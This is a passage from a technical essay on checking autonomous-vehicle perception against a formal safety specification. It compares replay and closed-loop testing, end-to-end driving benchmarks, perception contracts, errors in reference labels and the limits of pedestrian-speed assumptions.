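The recordings also stay valid when the other components change. Krook and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that simulates the complete vehicle's collision avoidance and measures the car's speed when it hits someone. A new brake controller changes that method's results, and its simulation has to produce enough impacts in every speed range. M3 either holds or fails at each moment of a recording, and testing it requires no impacts.

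Premise 3 is the weak spot because M2 sets no limit on light, weather, viewing angle or dirt on the lens, all of which affect a camera. No real perception system would keep its error within ε for every scene that M2 permits. Engineers need a narrower assumption for SENSE, and then they have to show that the car stays within it.

ACT doesn't satisfy premise 1. M4 refers to the acceleration that the car actually achieves, which depends on the car and the road as well as on ACT's output, so a log of brake pressures can't show what a new controller would have achieved. Krook and colleagues therefore require closed-loop tests for ACT, but these tests don't need the other two components. Because M4 doesn't refer to pedestrians or estimates, engineers can send scripted requests to the brakes. Such a test keeps the small loop through the wheels closed while leaving the large loop through traffic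 and the sensors open.

### Trackers and cameras that move

Real components are less clear-cut than M1 to M4. For example, the tracker in SENSE links successive sightings of a pedestrian into one path. To predict where she will appear in the next frame, it must account for how far the car moves between frames, so it takes the car's motion as an input. This looks like feedback, because the car's motion depends on PLAN, which depends on the tracker.

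A tracker that uses the car's own motion can still be tested without the feedback loop, because engineers can record the car's wheel speeds and turning rates with the images. However, the motion data and the images must come from the same drive. Suppose the tracker calculates the car's motion from PLAN's requests, and engineers run a new version of PLAN during the replay. The recorded car kept going at 50 km/h, but the new PLAN requests braking at 5 m/s². A parked van then hides the pedestrian for one second, during which the recorded car travelled 13.9 metres but the tracker calculates 11.4. When the pedestrian reappears, the tracker's prediction is 2.5 metres too far ahead, which violates M3 if ε is one metre. The test set-up causes this failure, which would not occur on the road because the car would have braked. The replay therefore has to use the requests that the recorded car carried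 out.

A related gap is that M1 to M4 treat the car's own position x as known exactly. If the tracker calculates the pedestrian's position along the road by adding her measured distance to an estimate of x, any error in that estimate passes into x̂_p. The error cancels out if PLAN subtracts the same estimate, but not if PLAN uses a different one. Writing M3 in terms of the distance between car and pedestrian would avoid the problem.

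A camera that the software can turn is harder to test because SENSE's output directly determines what SENSE receives next, without going through the car's motion. If the new software turns the camera left where the old software kept it pointing ahead, the recording contains no matching image to replay. Engineers therefore cannot test SENSE on inputs fixed in advance.

They could, however, split it into an estimator, which would have to locate any pedestrian who has been in view for, say, five frames, and a pointing program, which would have to cover every stretch of kerb at least twice a second. Recordings are enough to test the estimator. Testing the pointing program requires the camera and its motor, but not traffic. Alternatively, the recording vehicle could carry enough fixed cameras to cover every direction, and the test program could cut out whichever part of the scene the software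 selects. This also works for a zoom lens, but less well for exposure time, because software cannot recover detail from an image that is too dark.

### End-to-end drivers

An end-to-end driver is a learned system, usually one or more neural networks, that turns sensor signals into steering or a planned path. Its developers typically train it to imitate human drivers. Because it does not produce a separate position estimate, M3 and M1 do not apply. That leaves a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as staying in lane, and an accuracy measure taken from the training process.

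Ul Haq and colleagues studied the use of such a measure in place of a safety specification for steering networks. They tested three networks from a public competition, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. For the main comparison, they generated 90 simulated scenarios covering every pair of settings across 32 features of the road, vehicle, weather and surroundings. In online tests, a network failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. In offline tests, it failed if its average steering error on images from the same scenario was 2.5° or more.

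| Network | Scenarios failed online (of 90) | Of these, passed offline | Offline and online verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 60.0% |

When the offline and online verdicts disagreed, the scenario had almost always passed offline and failed online. Only two scenarios did the reverse, both by a narrow margin and on roads too short for the drift to grow. In one scenario that passed offline, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The researchers' best rule for predicting agreement, at 71%, covered Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings. Their most reliable rule overall predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads, where the two verdicts differed in 95% of cases.

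The researchers meant the offline threshold to be the steering error that would carry a car one metre off centre at 30 km/h within 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. The car travels 22.5 metres in that time, so if it points 2.5° off course and drives straight, it ends up one metre to the side. But a constant steering error makes the car follow a curve. If the 2.5° is the angle of the front wheels and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, the car is about four metres off after 2.7 seconds. So by the study's own reasoning the threshold was too lenient. The researchers report that halving it changed the counts but not the conclusion, which makes sense, because an average is the wrong measure here. It treats errors that alternate between left and right, and so mostly cancel, the same as errors that all go one way.

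The offline test did not meet the criterion's premises, so none of this refutes the criterion. Premise 3 failed as soon as the network's drift took the camera off the recorded path, and no one had proved that an average error below 2.5° keeps a car in its lane.

One could imagine a version that does meet the premises. The specification would require the network to steer back towards the centre by at least a stated amount from every position within a metre of the centre and every heading within a few degrees of the road's direction. A proof would have to show that a car steered this way never leaves that set of positions and headings. Engineers could then test the network on fixed images taken from across the set. A 2018 study by Codevilla and others, described by Ul Haq and colleagues, gives some support to this approach. Adding images from two cameras turned 30° to the left and right brought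 offline and online results closer together. The approach seems feasible for lane keeping on an empty road. For pedestrians, the set of situations would be vastly larger, and it is hard to see how to describe it without an explicit estimate of where the pedestrian is.

Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that offline testing is sufficient for a network that only warns the driver, because its predictions don't control the car. This is nearly right, but a driver who brakes at the warning also closes the loop, so a specification for the warning would need to hold for whatever the camera sees afterwards.

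A car can also drive differently in two settings even when a component's outputs match. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran three lane-keeping networks on a one-sixteenth-scale electric car and on a simulated copy of it. The steering predictions in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths the cars took were not. M4 fills this gap, since a specification for steering commands alone doesn't cover how the car responds to them.

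### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for much stronger end-to-end drivers. Open-loop metrics have also improved. Older ones measured displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human took. NAVSIM, now the main open-loop benchmark, has the driver plan four seconds ahead from a recorded moment and scores the plan for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the driver plans.

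*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. Across seven driving systems, displacement error correlated weakly with the closed-loop score. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with higher closed-loop scores. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst closed-loop score. NAVSIM's combined score was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

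That is impressive for an open-loop score, but a ranking shows only which drivers are better than others, and all eight could be unsafe. The collision-avoidance score alone had a correlation of just 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed loop, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the benchmarks reward. Eight drivers are also a small sample. Wang and colleagues recount that researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but it did not hold across families.

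Other comparisons are mixed. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which scored five drivers both ways, the same driver was worst in open loop and closed loop, but the order of UniAD and another driver, VAD, was inconsistent. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained UniAD and SparseDrive further on artificial near-collisions. UniAD's displacement error on similar scenes, measured three seconds ahead, fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, but its collision rate in 2,000 closed-loop runs fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's displacement error rose from 1.97 to 2.39 metres while its collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, so choosing between its two versions by displacement error would have favoured the one that crashed more often.

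Ordinary turns at junctions show the cause most clearly. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* that four leading driving systems planned 86–95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM. In three closed-loop simulators, they passed between 9% and 68%, even under a more relaxed rule. In most failures the car left the road or hit something beside it, while collisions with other vehicles explained only about a tenth.

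To find out why, the researchers changed the car's position and heading at the entrance to the junction. Moving it sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect, but rotating it by 4° made three drivers fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. When the researchers corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, about half of the failed turns succeeded. NAVSIM contains only situations that a human driver reached, and a human rarely enters a junction pointing 4° the wrong way. One driver's plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it planned from its own. Only the inputs differed, so the increase shows how far premise 3 failed.

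Closed-loop scores have problems too, so not every disagreement counts against open-loop testing. In the same study, a driver called WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that Bench2Drive's standard controller can replace a driver's own steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, so the benchmark may partly be scoring its own controller. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) compared UniAD and VAD in simulated motorway roadworks and got closed-loop scores of 0.65 and 0.63 from a single run, too close to rank them. But closed-loop testing also showed that UniAD got further along its routes and broke more rules. A replay can't show that trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

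The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists four reasons for the disagreement, each corresponding to something the criterion or the proof would have to supply. First, open-loop tests use situations that an expert driver reached, whereas a vehicle in closed loop meets situations it brings about itself, so premise 3 fails. Second, open-loop tests penalise sensible alternatives to what the human did, because they score similarity to the human, which is not a safety specification. Third, they leave out other road users' reactions, which a proof would have to cover with a model such as M2. Fourth, closed-loop results depend on the controller that carries out the plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a plan can score well even though its points are hard for the controller to follow. A contract between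 PLAN and ACT would forbid such a plan.

Some end-to-end drivers keep intermediate results that engineers could check. SparseDrive outputs the vehicles it detects as well as a planned path. Before the extra training, it placed a detection within two metres of the threatening vehicle in 93.5% of the closed-loop observations where that vehicle was unobstructed and 5 to 35 metres away, but it still crashed in more than half the runs. After the training this figure was 96.7%, a small change compared with the fall in collisions. Theocharous and colleagues conclude that better detection can't explain the improvement, so most of the fault lay in planning. A check of the detections alone would have been a valid test of detection. But the network's planner uses learned internal signals as well as the detections, so nothing like M1 constrains what it does with them.

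The two-controller design of Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian offers a way around this if an end-to-end driver serves as the nominal controller. The learned driver would then need no safety specification beyond the bounds on its requested acceleration. The safety controller would still need an estimate of the pedestrian's position from a separate SENSE component, which engineers could check against M3 on recordings.

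## Checking a perception specification on recorded data

To check SENSE against M3 on recordings, engineers first drive a car with the planned sensors and store the raw signals from its cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance). They build reference data, usually by having people mark every pedestrian in the stored images and laser scans. They then run a version of SENSE on the stored signals, pair its estimates with the reference positions, and evaluate M3 at each time step.

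Developers must check SENSE on recordings they did not use to train it, because a neural network can do well on images it has already seen and badly on new ones. Repeatedly adjusting SENSE until it passes on one fixed set of recordings gradually causes the same problem.

### A short log

Suppose the recorded car drives at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing still in its path. SENSE has a range of 50 metres, ε is one metre, and the log has an entry every half second (real systems produce ten or more a second). The table gives distances ahead of the car, and a positive error means SENSE places the pedestrian too far away.

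| Time | Reference distance | SENSE's distance | Error | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 54 m | 57.0 m | +3.0 m | Holds, because she is out of range |
| 0.5 s | 47 m | 47.6 m | +0.6 m | Holds, because the error is below ε |
| 1.0 s | 40 m | 36.0 m | −4.0 m | Holds, because she seems too close |
| 1.5 s | 33 m | 34.7 m | +1.7 m | Violated |
| 2.0 s | 26 m | No pedestrian reported | None | Depends on a definition |
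| 2.5 s | 19 m | 19.2 m | +0.2 m | Holds |

The error at 1.0 s is the largest in the table, but it would only make the car brake early. The error at 1.5 s is less than half as large but breaks the specification, even though PLAN would not have had to brake until the estimated distance fell to about 15 metres.

At 2.0 s there is no estimate to put into the formula. If the checking program skips such entries, a version of SENSE that never detects anybody passes every test. The specification therefore has to define x̂_p for a pedestrian whom SENSE doesn't report, and the definition should match what PLAN does in that case. If PLAN treats an empty report as a clear road, x̂_p should be infinite, and every miss within range violates M3. If SENSE contains a tracker that carries its last estimate forward, PLAN instead receives 34.7 − 7 = 27.7 metres. This is 1.7 metres too far because the previous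 estimate was wrong. If that estimate had been correct, the tracker would have satisfied M3 despite the missed detection.

The other half of M3 requires that a person in front of the car is also in front of it in the estimate. The limit on ε doesn't ensure this. At 3.5 s the pedestrian is 5 metres ahead. If SENSE placed her half a metre behind the front of the car, the error would be −5.5 metres, which the limit allows, but PLAN would ignore her because it would treat her as someone the car had already passed.

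With several pedestrians, the program must also decide which estimate belongs to which person. Benchmarks usually pair an estimate with the nearest reference object within a fixed distance, such as two metres. Suppose SENSE reports four of five people standing close together on the road. The pairing counts one person as undetected, although PLAN would stop for the people next to her. Engineers can avoid this by requiring only that the nearest reported person in the car's path be at most ε further away than the nearest real one. For people already in the path, this requirement is enough for the stopping proof.

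### Counting encounters

The log's six entries contain one or two violations, depending on the definition, but engineers should record one violated encounter. An encounter runs from the moment the pedestrian comes within range until the car has passed her. Krook and colleagues set the permitted chance of an impact per event, so the evidence about SENSE should also be counted per event.

A count of frames, the single time steps of a log, also depends on factors unrelated to safety, such as the frame rate. A one-second error fills two frames in the invented log and thirty in a log with thirty frames a second. Frames are not independent either, because if low sun blinds the camera at one moment, it probably still does a tenth of a second later. So 1,000 frames from ten encounters provide much less evidence about SENSE than 1,000 encounters do. And since the proof stops applying at the first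 violation, one bad frame leaves the rest of the encounter uncovered.

Counting failures by frame and by encounter can give very different results. Suppose two versions of SENSE are tested on 100 encounters, each with one pedestrian and 100 frames. Version A loses every pedestrian for a single frame, while version B tracks 99 of them perfectly and never detects the other one. Both miss the pedestrian in 1% of frames. Counted by encounter, A fails 100 times and B fails once, although A is probably safer.

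If a gap of one frame is harmless, the specification should be changed to permit it, rather than abandoned in favor of counting frames. Engineers could require SENSE to carry its last estimate forward for one frame, add the resulting error to the model, and repeat the proof. Version A would then pass every encounter as long as the estimates it carries forward stay within ε, and version B would still fail the encounter in which it never detected the pedestrian.

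### Requirements over several frames

To limit the length of a gap, engineers need a language that can describe sequences of frames. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, motivate such a language with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the software did not settle on an object class for her and so could not predict her path. A frame-by-frame score would not show this as a single continuing fault. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose requiring the software to assign a class to each new object within one second and keep it until the object disappears. In a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a cyclist's label changed to pedestrian in the third frame, which breaks this rule. A looser version would require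 the right class in at least four frames out of five.

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a language by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, combines temporal logic operators with variables for individual objects and operations on the regions that objects occupy. A program reads a recorded stream of detections and reports whether a formula holds. The computing time can become impractically long for arbitrary formulas, so the researchers identify a part of the language for which it grows only polynomially. The logic can also compare detections with reference data, as M3 requires, although their examples use one stream at a time.

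Some formulas need no reference data. For example, engineers can require that objects do not jump implausibly far between frames, or that every three-dimensional box around an object contains at least one lidar point. In the invented log, SENSE's distance estimate shrinks by only 1.3 metres between 1.0 s and 1.5 s, while the car covers 7 metres. If both estimates were right, the pedestrian ran 5.7 metres away from the car in half a second, or more than 11 m/s, which is faster than a sprint. A program can therefore detect that at least one of the estimates is badly wrong without knowing where she was. Because these checks need no labels, engineers can run them on far more driving than they could label. But the checks cannot establish M3, because a version of SENSE that always places people two metres too far away would pass, as its estimates are consistent with each other.

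The tool *PerceMon* (2021) uses a related logic to check perception output while the system is running. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) describes a way to search recorded streams for patterns, such as objects with particular attributes. Engineers could use such a search to extract encounters from a large archive, but it would find only pedestrians that a person or an earlier program had annotated.

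### Errors in the reference data

Every source of reference data has errors, including images labelled by people. Satellite positioning with correction signals can locate a person to within a few centimetres, but is less accurate near tall buildings. It also works only for people who carry a receiver, and a backpack holding one changes how they appear to the sensors. A drone can record what is behind parked vans, but not what is under trees. Labels made from the car's own recordings are available for any drive, but they have the same blind spots as the sensors under test.

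Engineers can allow for error in the reference position if they know its maximum size. If the reference is accurate to within r metres, a measured error of at most ε − r certainly satisfies M3, one above ε + r certainly violates it, and anything in between is undecided. With ε at one metre and r at 0.2, the +0.6 in the log satisfies M3 and the +1.7 violates it. If r is 0.5, the +0.6 becomes undecided, because the true error could be as large as 1.1 metres. For a safety claim, engineers should count undecided cases as violations or measure them again with a better reference, so a poor reference makes a good SENSE hard to approve.

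Timing errors become position errors when the car is moving. If the clocks of SENSE and the reference system differ by 50 milliseconds, a car at 14 m/s travels 0.7 metres in that time, which is most of ε. Researchers who combine several sensors commonly limit each frame to readings whose times differ by less than a set threshold, and r should include that threshold too.

Missing labels are more dangerous because no tolerance can make up for them. If neither SENSE nor the labellers noticed a pedestrian in dark clothing, the log contains no encounter with her and therefore no violation. If SENSE fails in 10 of 10,000 encounters and the labellers also missed the pedestrian in five of those, the measured failure rate is about half the real one. A false label, such as one on a signpost, produces a false violation that engineers will probably discover when they investigate it, but a missing label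 leaves them no violation to investigate. Checking even part of the recordings against an independent source, such as a drone or a second lidar, would show how often labels are missing.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues looked for faulty labels in another way. They ran their formulas on the labels of public driving datasets, as if the labels were the output of a perception system, and found inconsistencies. This catches a label that disappears for one frame, but not a person who was never labelled. The safety case that Krook and colleagues sketch does not address errors in the reference data, so a real one would also have to claim that those data are accurate enough for the failure rate that SENSE must meet.

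### Accuracy scores

Developers usually compare perception systems by scores such as mean average precision, which reflects how many real objects a detector finds and how many it reports that do not exist. Other scores, such as MOTA, rate how well a tracker follows objects over time. In *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving*, Rieken and Maurer (2020) object that common tracking scores cannot rank errors by how much they matter in a given traffic situation, and they add criteria for which objects are relevant. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane, which lowers recall, the share of real objects found, exactly as much as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

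An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. A version of SENSE that places every pedestrian 0.9 metres too far away has an average error of 0.9 metres and never violates M3. Another version, with errors of 0.1 metres in 49 encounters and 3 metres in the fiftieth, has a better average of about 0.16 metres but violates M3 once in every 50 encounters. The distribution of errors below ε doesn't matter for M3 because, as Krook and colleagues point out, the proof covers every combination of permitted errors, and engineers don't need to know their exact probability distribution.

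Kaul and colleagues keep the idea of a score but weight each error by the braking it would call for. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with a reaction time t needs a deceleration of

v² / (2(R − vt))

Before scoring an error, the method checks whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds, given moderate limits on how each may accelerate. The score for a missed object is the highest braking deceleration needed to avoid it at any point during the miss. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the miss at 26 metres in the invented log scores 4.5 m/s², which is firm braking. A miss at 10 metres would require almost 17 m/s², more than a car can achieve, so the score is capped at 10. The method also calculates the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

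On two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds, so a plain error count consists mostly of errors that would have required little of the car. That share depends on the choice of thresholds, however, and there is no proof that errors below them cannot lead to a collision. The collision check also ignores lanes and road edges. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for sorting through perception failures, but say the scores do not replace closed-loop safety validation.

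The scores also depend on the recorded car's speed, so they become outdated when a new planner approaches junctions more slowly. M3 results remain usable as long as the proof covers the new planner, so M3 is the better basis for a safety claim. Scores like those of Kaul and colleagues are more useful for deciding which of a thousand violations to examine first.

### Phantom pedestrians

M3 limits errors in one direction only, so a SENSE program that ignores its sensors and always reports someone one metre ahead satisfies it with ε at one metre, because no real pedestrian in front of the car can be more than one metre closer than that. Phantoms therefore need their own requirement. Counting them per hour or per kilometre makes more sense than counting them per encounter, because they usually appear when no pedestrian is there. One possible rule is that whenever SENSE reports someone close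 enough to trigger braking, a real person must be within a stated distance of the reported position. Tightening M3 may increase the number of phantoms, so engineers have to test both requirements on the same version of the software.

A phantom's effect also depends on how long it lasts. Kaul and colleagues multiply its duration by the average braking it would require, which gives the total speed lost. In one nuScenes recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but the total speed loss came to 7.2 m/s for a car travelling at about 8 m/s. A limit on the braking demand in each frame could allow this phantom, so a requirement on phantoms should also cover their duration.

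### Testing only where errors can matter

M3 comes from a proof, but engineers can also simulate perception failures to find out what perception must get right. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied an emergency braking system that uses radar to measure distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies whether there is a car ahead. They required that the vehicle never hit a stationary car, and varied its starting speed from 0 to 40 mph and its starting distance from 0 to 60 metres.

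The researchers ran the simulation with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and again with one that is always wrong. Some starting conditions end in a crash even with the perfect classifier, so better perception would not help, and others are safe even with the useless one. The remaining conditions form the region of uncertainty, where the vehicle is safe if the classifier works and crashes if it doesn't. The real classifier needs testing only in this region, and this test needs no vehicle simulation. The researchers generated road pictures, varying the other car's position and the brightness, and looked for pictures that the network got wrong. They then fed those mistakes back into the full simulation.

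Not every mistake inside the region caused a crash. At 25 mph, failing to recognise a car 40 metres ahead led to a collision, but failing to recognise one at 45 metres did not. At 27 mph, the error at 45 metres also led to a collision. When the researchers moved that car sideways in the picture, to a place where the network recognised it, the collision disappeared, which confirms that the misclassification caused it. They also tested a second network, which had an isolated error with a car less than 5 metres away. This error had no effect on safety because the system doesn't use the camera at that distance, but it would still have lowered an accuracy score.

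How much testing this saves depends on the rest of the vehicle. In the emergency braking system, the radar could still stop a slow car without the camera. The car in the invented log has no such backup, so if SENSE reports nobody, the car hits the pedestrian at any speed. Its region of uncertainty therefore includes every distance from which a car with perfect perception could have stopped. The region changes with the brakes and the planner, so engineers have to recompute it after updating either.

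The always-wrong classifier is meant to represent the worst case, but a real classifier that alternates between right and wrong could in principle do more harm if each change resets something in the controller. Engineers would need to rule this out before they skip tests outside the region. Dreossi and colleagues present their method as a search for failures and leave its use in proofs to future work.

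### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois combines recorded errors with a proof. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) define a perception contract as a rule that maps each true state of the vehicle to the set of estimates perception may produce. The real perception system's estimates must fall inside the set (conformance), and the vehicle must be safe whichever estimates from the set the controller receives (correctness). M3 has the same form. For a pedestrian 33 metres ahead, it permits any estimate from 0 to 34 metres.

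Krook and colleagues take ε from the proof and then check whether SENSE achieves it, whereas Li and colleagues first measure the errors and then fit the contract to them. The error permitted by Li and colleagues' contract can therefore vary with the vehicle's state. Li and colleagues then calculate every position the vehicle could reach with estimates that the contract permits. If any of these positions are unsafe, they divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the environmental conditions with the largest errors, and fit the contract again.

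They tried this on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera and a neural network that finds reference points on the runway. They varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After twelve rounds, they had a set of lighting conditions under which the proof succeeded. It excluded very dark and very bright conditions, and some conditions of nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun hid the runway. The aircraft stayed in its safety corridor in all 30 simulated landings within the permitted conditions, but left it in eight of ten landings outside them. For a car, a result like this could become a limit on the ODD.

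The weak point is conformance. Li and colleagues aimed for at least 90% of estimates to fall inside the contract's set. To choose the number of samples, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one:

n = ln(1/c) / (2g²)

Here g is the permitted gap between the two shares and c is the accepted chance that the gap is larger. With g at 1% and c at 0.1%, n is about 34,500, and they used 40,000 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn. The algorithm fits the contract to the samples themselves, so a fresh set gives a more reliable figure. The 30 landings provided a fresh set of about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% conformed to the contract.

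That still leaves around 400 estimates outside the set, or about 14 per landing on average, whereas the proof assumes there are none. If a landing is equivalent to an encounter, any landing with even one such estimate counts as a violation, and the proof doesn't cover it. One of the 30 landings left the range of positions predicted in the proof, although it stayed within the corridor. The simulations suggest that the occasional bad estimate did little harm, but the proof doesn't establish this.

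Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the idea to cars. During driving, their software uses the contract to work out which true states could have produced an estimate, then controls the car as if the most dangerous of them were real. PLAN does something similar when it subtracts ε from the estimated distance. In a driving simulator, the researchers tested one car following another in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With neural networks doing the perception, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, all of them in bad weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and increased driving time by 2.8% on average.

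In the other 12, the set that the software calculated sometimes did not contain the true state, so conformance failed. On test data not used for fitting, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. These results support the division of labour in the 2022 argument, since the controllers were safe whenever perception was perfect, and the remaining failures could be traced in the logs to perception errors larger than the contract allowed.

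All of these figures hold only for conditions like those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) notes that contracts and similar methods give no guarantee once the visual conditions change. Its method describes perception errors by ranges of probabilities estimated from data, and calculates the highest chance of an unsafe outcome that those ranges allow. Engineers then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that its error probabilities lie within the same ranges. The result is a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs". In tests on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, the confidence fell when the environment differed from the one used to build the model. The method therefore gives a weaker guarantee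 in unfamiliar conditions instead of an invalid one, but it needs recordings from those conditions.

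## Whether recorded data match what the vehicle will meet

Engineers can draw conclusions about the road from recordings only under two assumptions. The first is that pedestrians move as M2 allows, both in the recordings and on the roads where the car will drive. The second is that the recordings include the situations the car's own driving brings about, since that driving determines what its sensors see.

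### The pedestrian-speed limit

M2 limits v_p, the pedestrian's speed towards the road, to between 0 and 10. Krook and colleagues use this limit to determine which recordings count when engineers check SENSE, and also as a claim about everyone who might step into the road anywhere in the ODD. They do not prove this claim, but expect that stating it formally will help whoever has to validate it.

Engineers can calculate v_p for the recordings from the reference positions, but the accuracy depends on the time interval. If each position is accurate to 0.2 metres, a speed calculated over a tenth of a second can be wrong by 4 m/s, so someone walking at 1 m/s may seem to exceed a limit of 10 km/h (2.8 m/s). Over a full second the possible error falls to 0.4 m/s, but the average hides a short burst of running.

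The missing unit determines how many recordings drop out. A limit of 10 m/s excludes hardly anyone, but a limit of 10 km/h excludes everyone who runs faster than a jog, and a planner built on the lower limit doesn't account for those people. For example, a car 4.5 metres long is travelling at 50 km/h and is 8 metres from a woman standing 2.6 metres to the side of its path. At 10 km/h she would need 0.94 seconds to reach the path, and the car will have passed her completely after 0.90 seconds, so PLAN may keep its speed. If she sets off at 18 km/h, she is in the path after 0.52 seconds. Even if the car brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment she moves, it hits her at about 29 km/h. SENSE, PLAN and ACT have all met their specifications, and the fault is in M2.

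The lower limit can also be wrong. Because v_p can't be negative, pedestrians in the model never turn back. A real pedestrian may cross the car's path, notice that she has dropped her phone, and re-enter the path from the far side with a negative v_p. A proof based on M2 doesn't cover her, and a program that applies M2 literally would discard the recording. Extending the range to −10 to 10 would include her, but engineers would have to repeat the proof.

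Checking the roads is harder than checking the recordings. Engineers could measure walking and running speeds with roadside cameras or drones, but most of the people measured would be walking along the pavement. M2 has to hold for the people who end up in front of the car, including children chasing a ball and passengers running for a bus. If one passer-by in a thousand runs, but one in ten of those who step out unexpectedly does, the one-in-ten rate is the relevant one for M2.

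No sample can show that nobody will ever exceed the limit, so a realistic safety case would assume that people violate M2 with a small probability. The safety case that Krook and colleagues sketch assigns M2 no share of the permitted violation probability. The fraction of recorded encounters that engineers had to discard shows how often people broke the limit, which gives a first estimate of that share. This estimate depends on how the recording car was driven, since pedestrians may hurry when a car approaches fast and stroll when it slows down for them.

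Assumptions without evidence are common in this field. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers that give formal guarantees for machines under software control, such as cars and drones. More than half of the labels assigned to these assumptions concern the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concern sensing or perception. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some papers may have left out such assumptions for lack of space. One testable assumption they cite is that the data a system meets in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to design it. This assumption is especially doubtful for a car that chooses its own speed and position.

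### Situations the car brings about itself

Suppose SENSE uses a single camera, mounted 1.4 metres above the road, and estimates a pedestrian's distance from the angle at which the camera sees her feet. At 40 metres, her feet are 2.0° below the horizontal. When the car brakes, its nose dips. If it dips by 0.2° and SENSE doesn't correct for this, her feet appear 1.8° below the horizontal, and SENSE places her about 44 metres away. With ε at one metre, this violates M3, and the error is dangerous because she is closer than SENSE estimates. Real systems estimate the dip to correct for it and usually combine several sensors, but engineers still have to test the correction on images taken during braking. A recording by a driver who braked early and gently contains few images with a large dip.

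This is an example of closed-loop distribution shift, the difference between the situations in a test set and those the vehicle brings about by its own driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider it manageable for sensing in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye that introduced the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. They argue that developers can validate sensing offline, on recordings with reference data, and estimate that this takes about 10⁵ hours of data. In a footnote, they concede that the car's actions might change how it views its surroundings, but say that data augmentation, which means altering recorded data to produce additional examples, can get around this.

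Whether that reply works depends on the kind of change. A dip of 0.2° only rotates the camera, so engineers can imitate it by shifting the image up by a few rows of pixels. Moving the camera sideways can reveal things that the recording doesn't show. Suppose a parked van's corner is 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead, partly behind it. If the car drives half a metre further to the left, the edge of the hidden area moves by half a metre where she is standing, which is enough to reveal most of her. The recording has no pixels for the part of her the van hid, so the software would have to invent them. Peper and colleagues mention newer methods that build a three-dimensional scene from images and render it from other positions, but they consider it an open question whether these reconstructions are reliable enough for safety guarantees.

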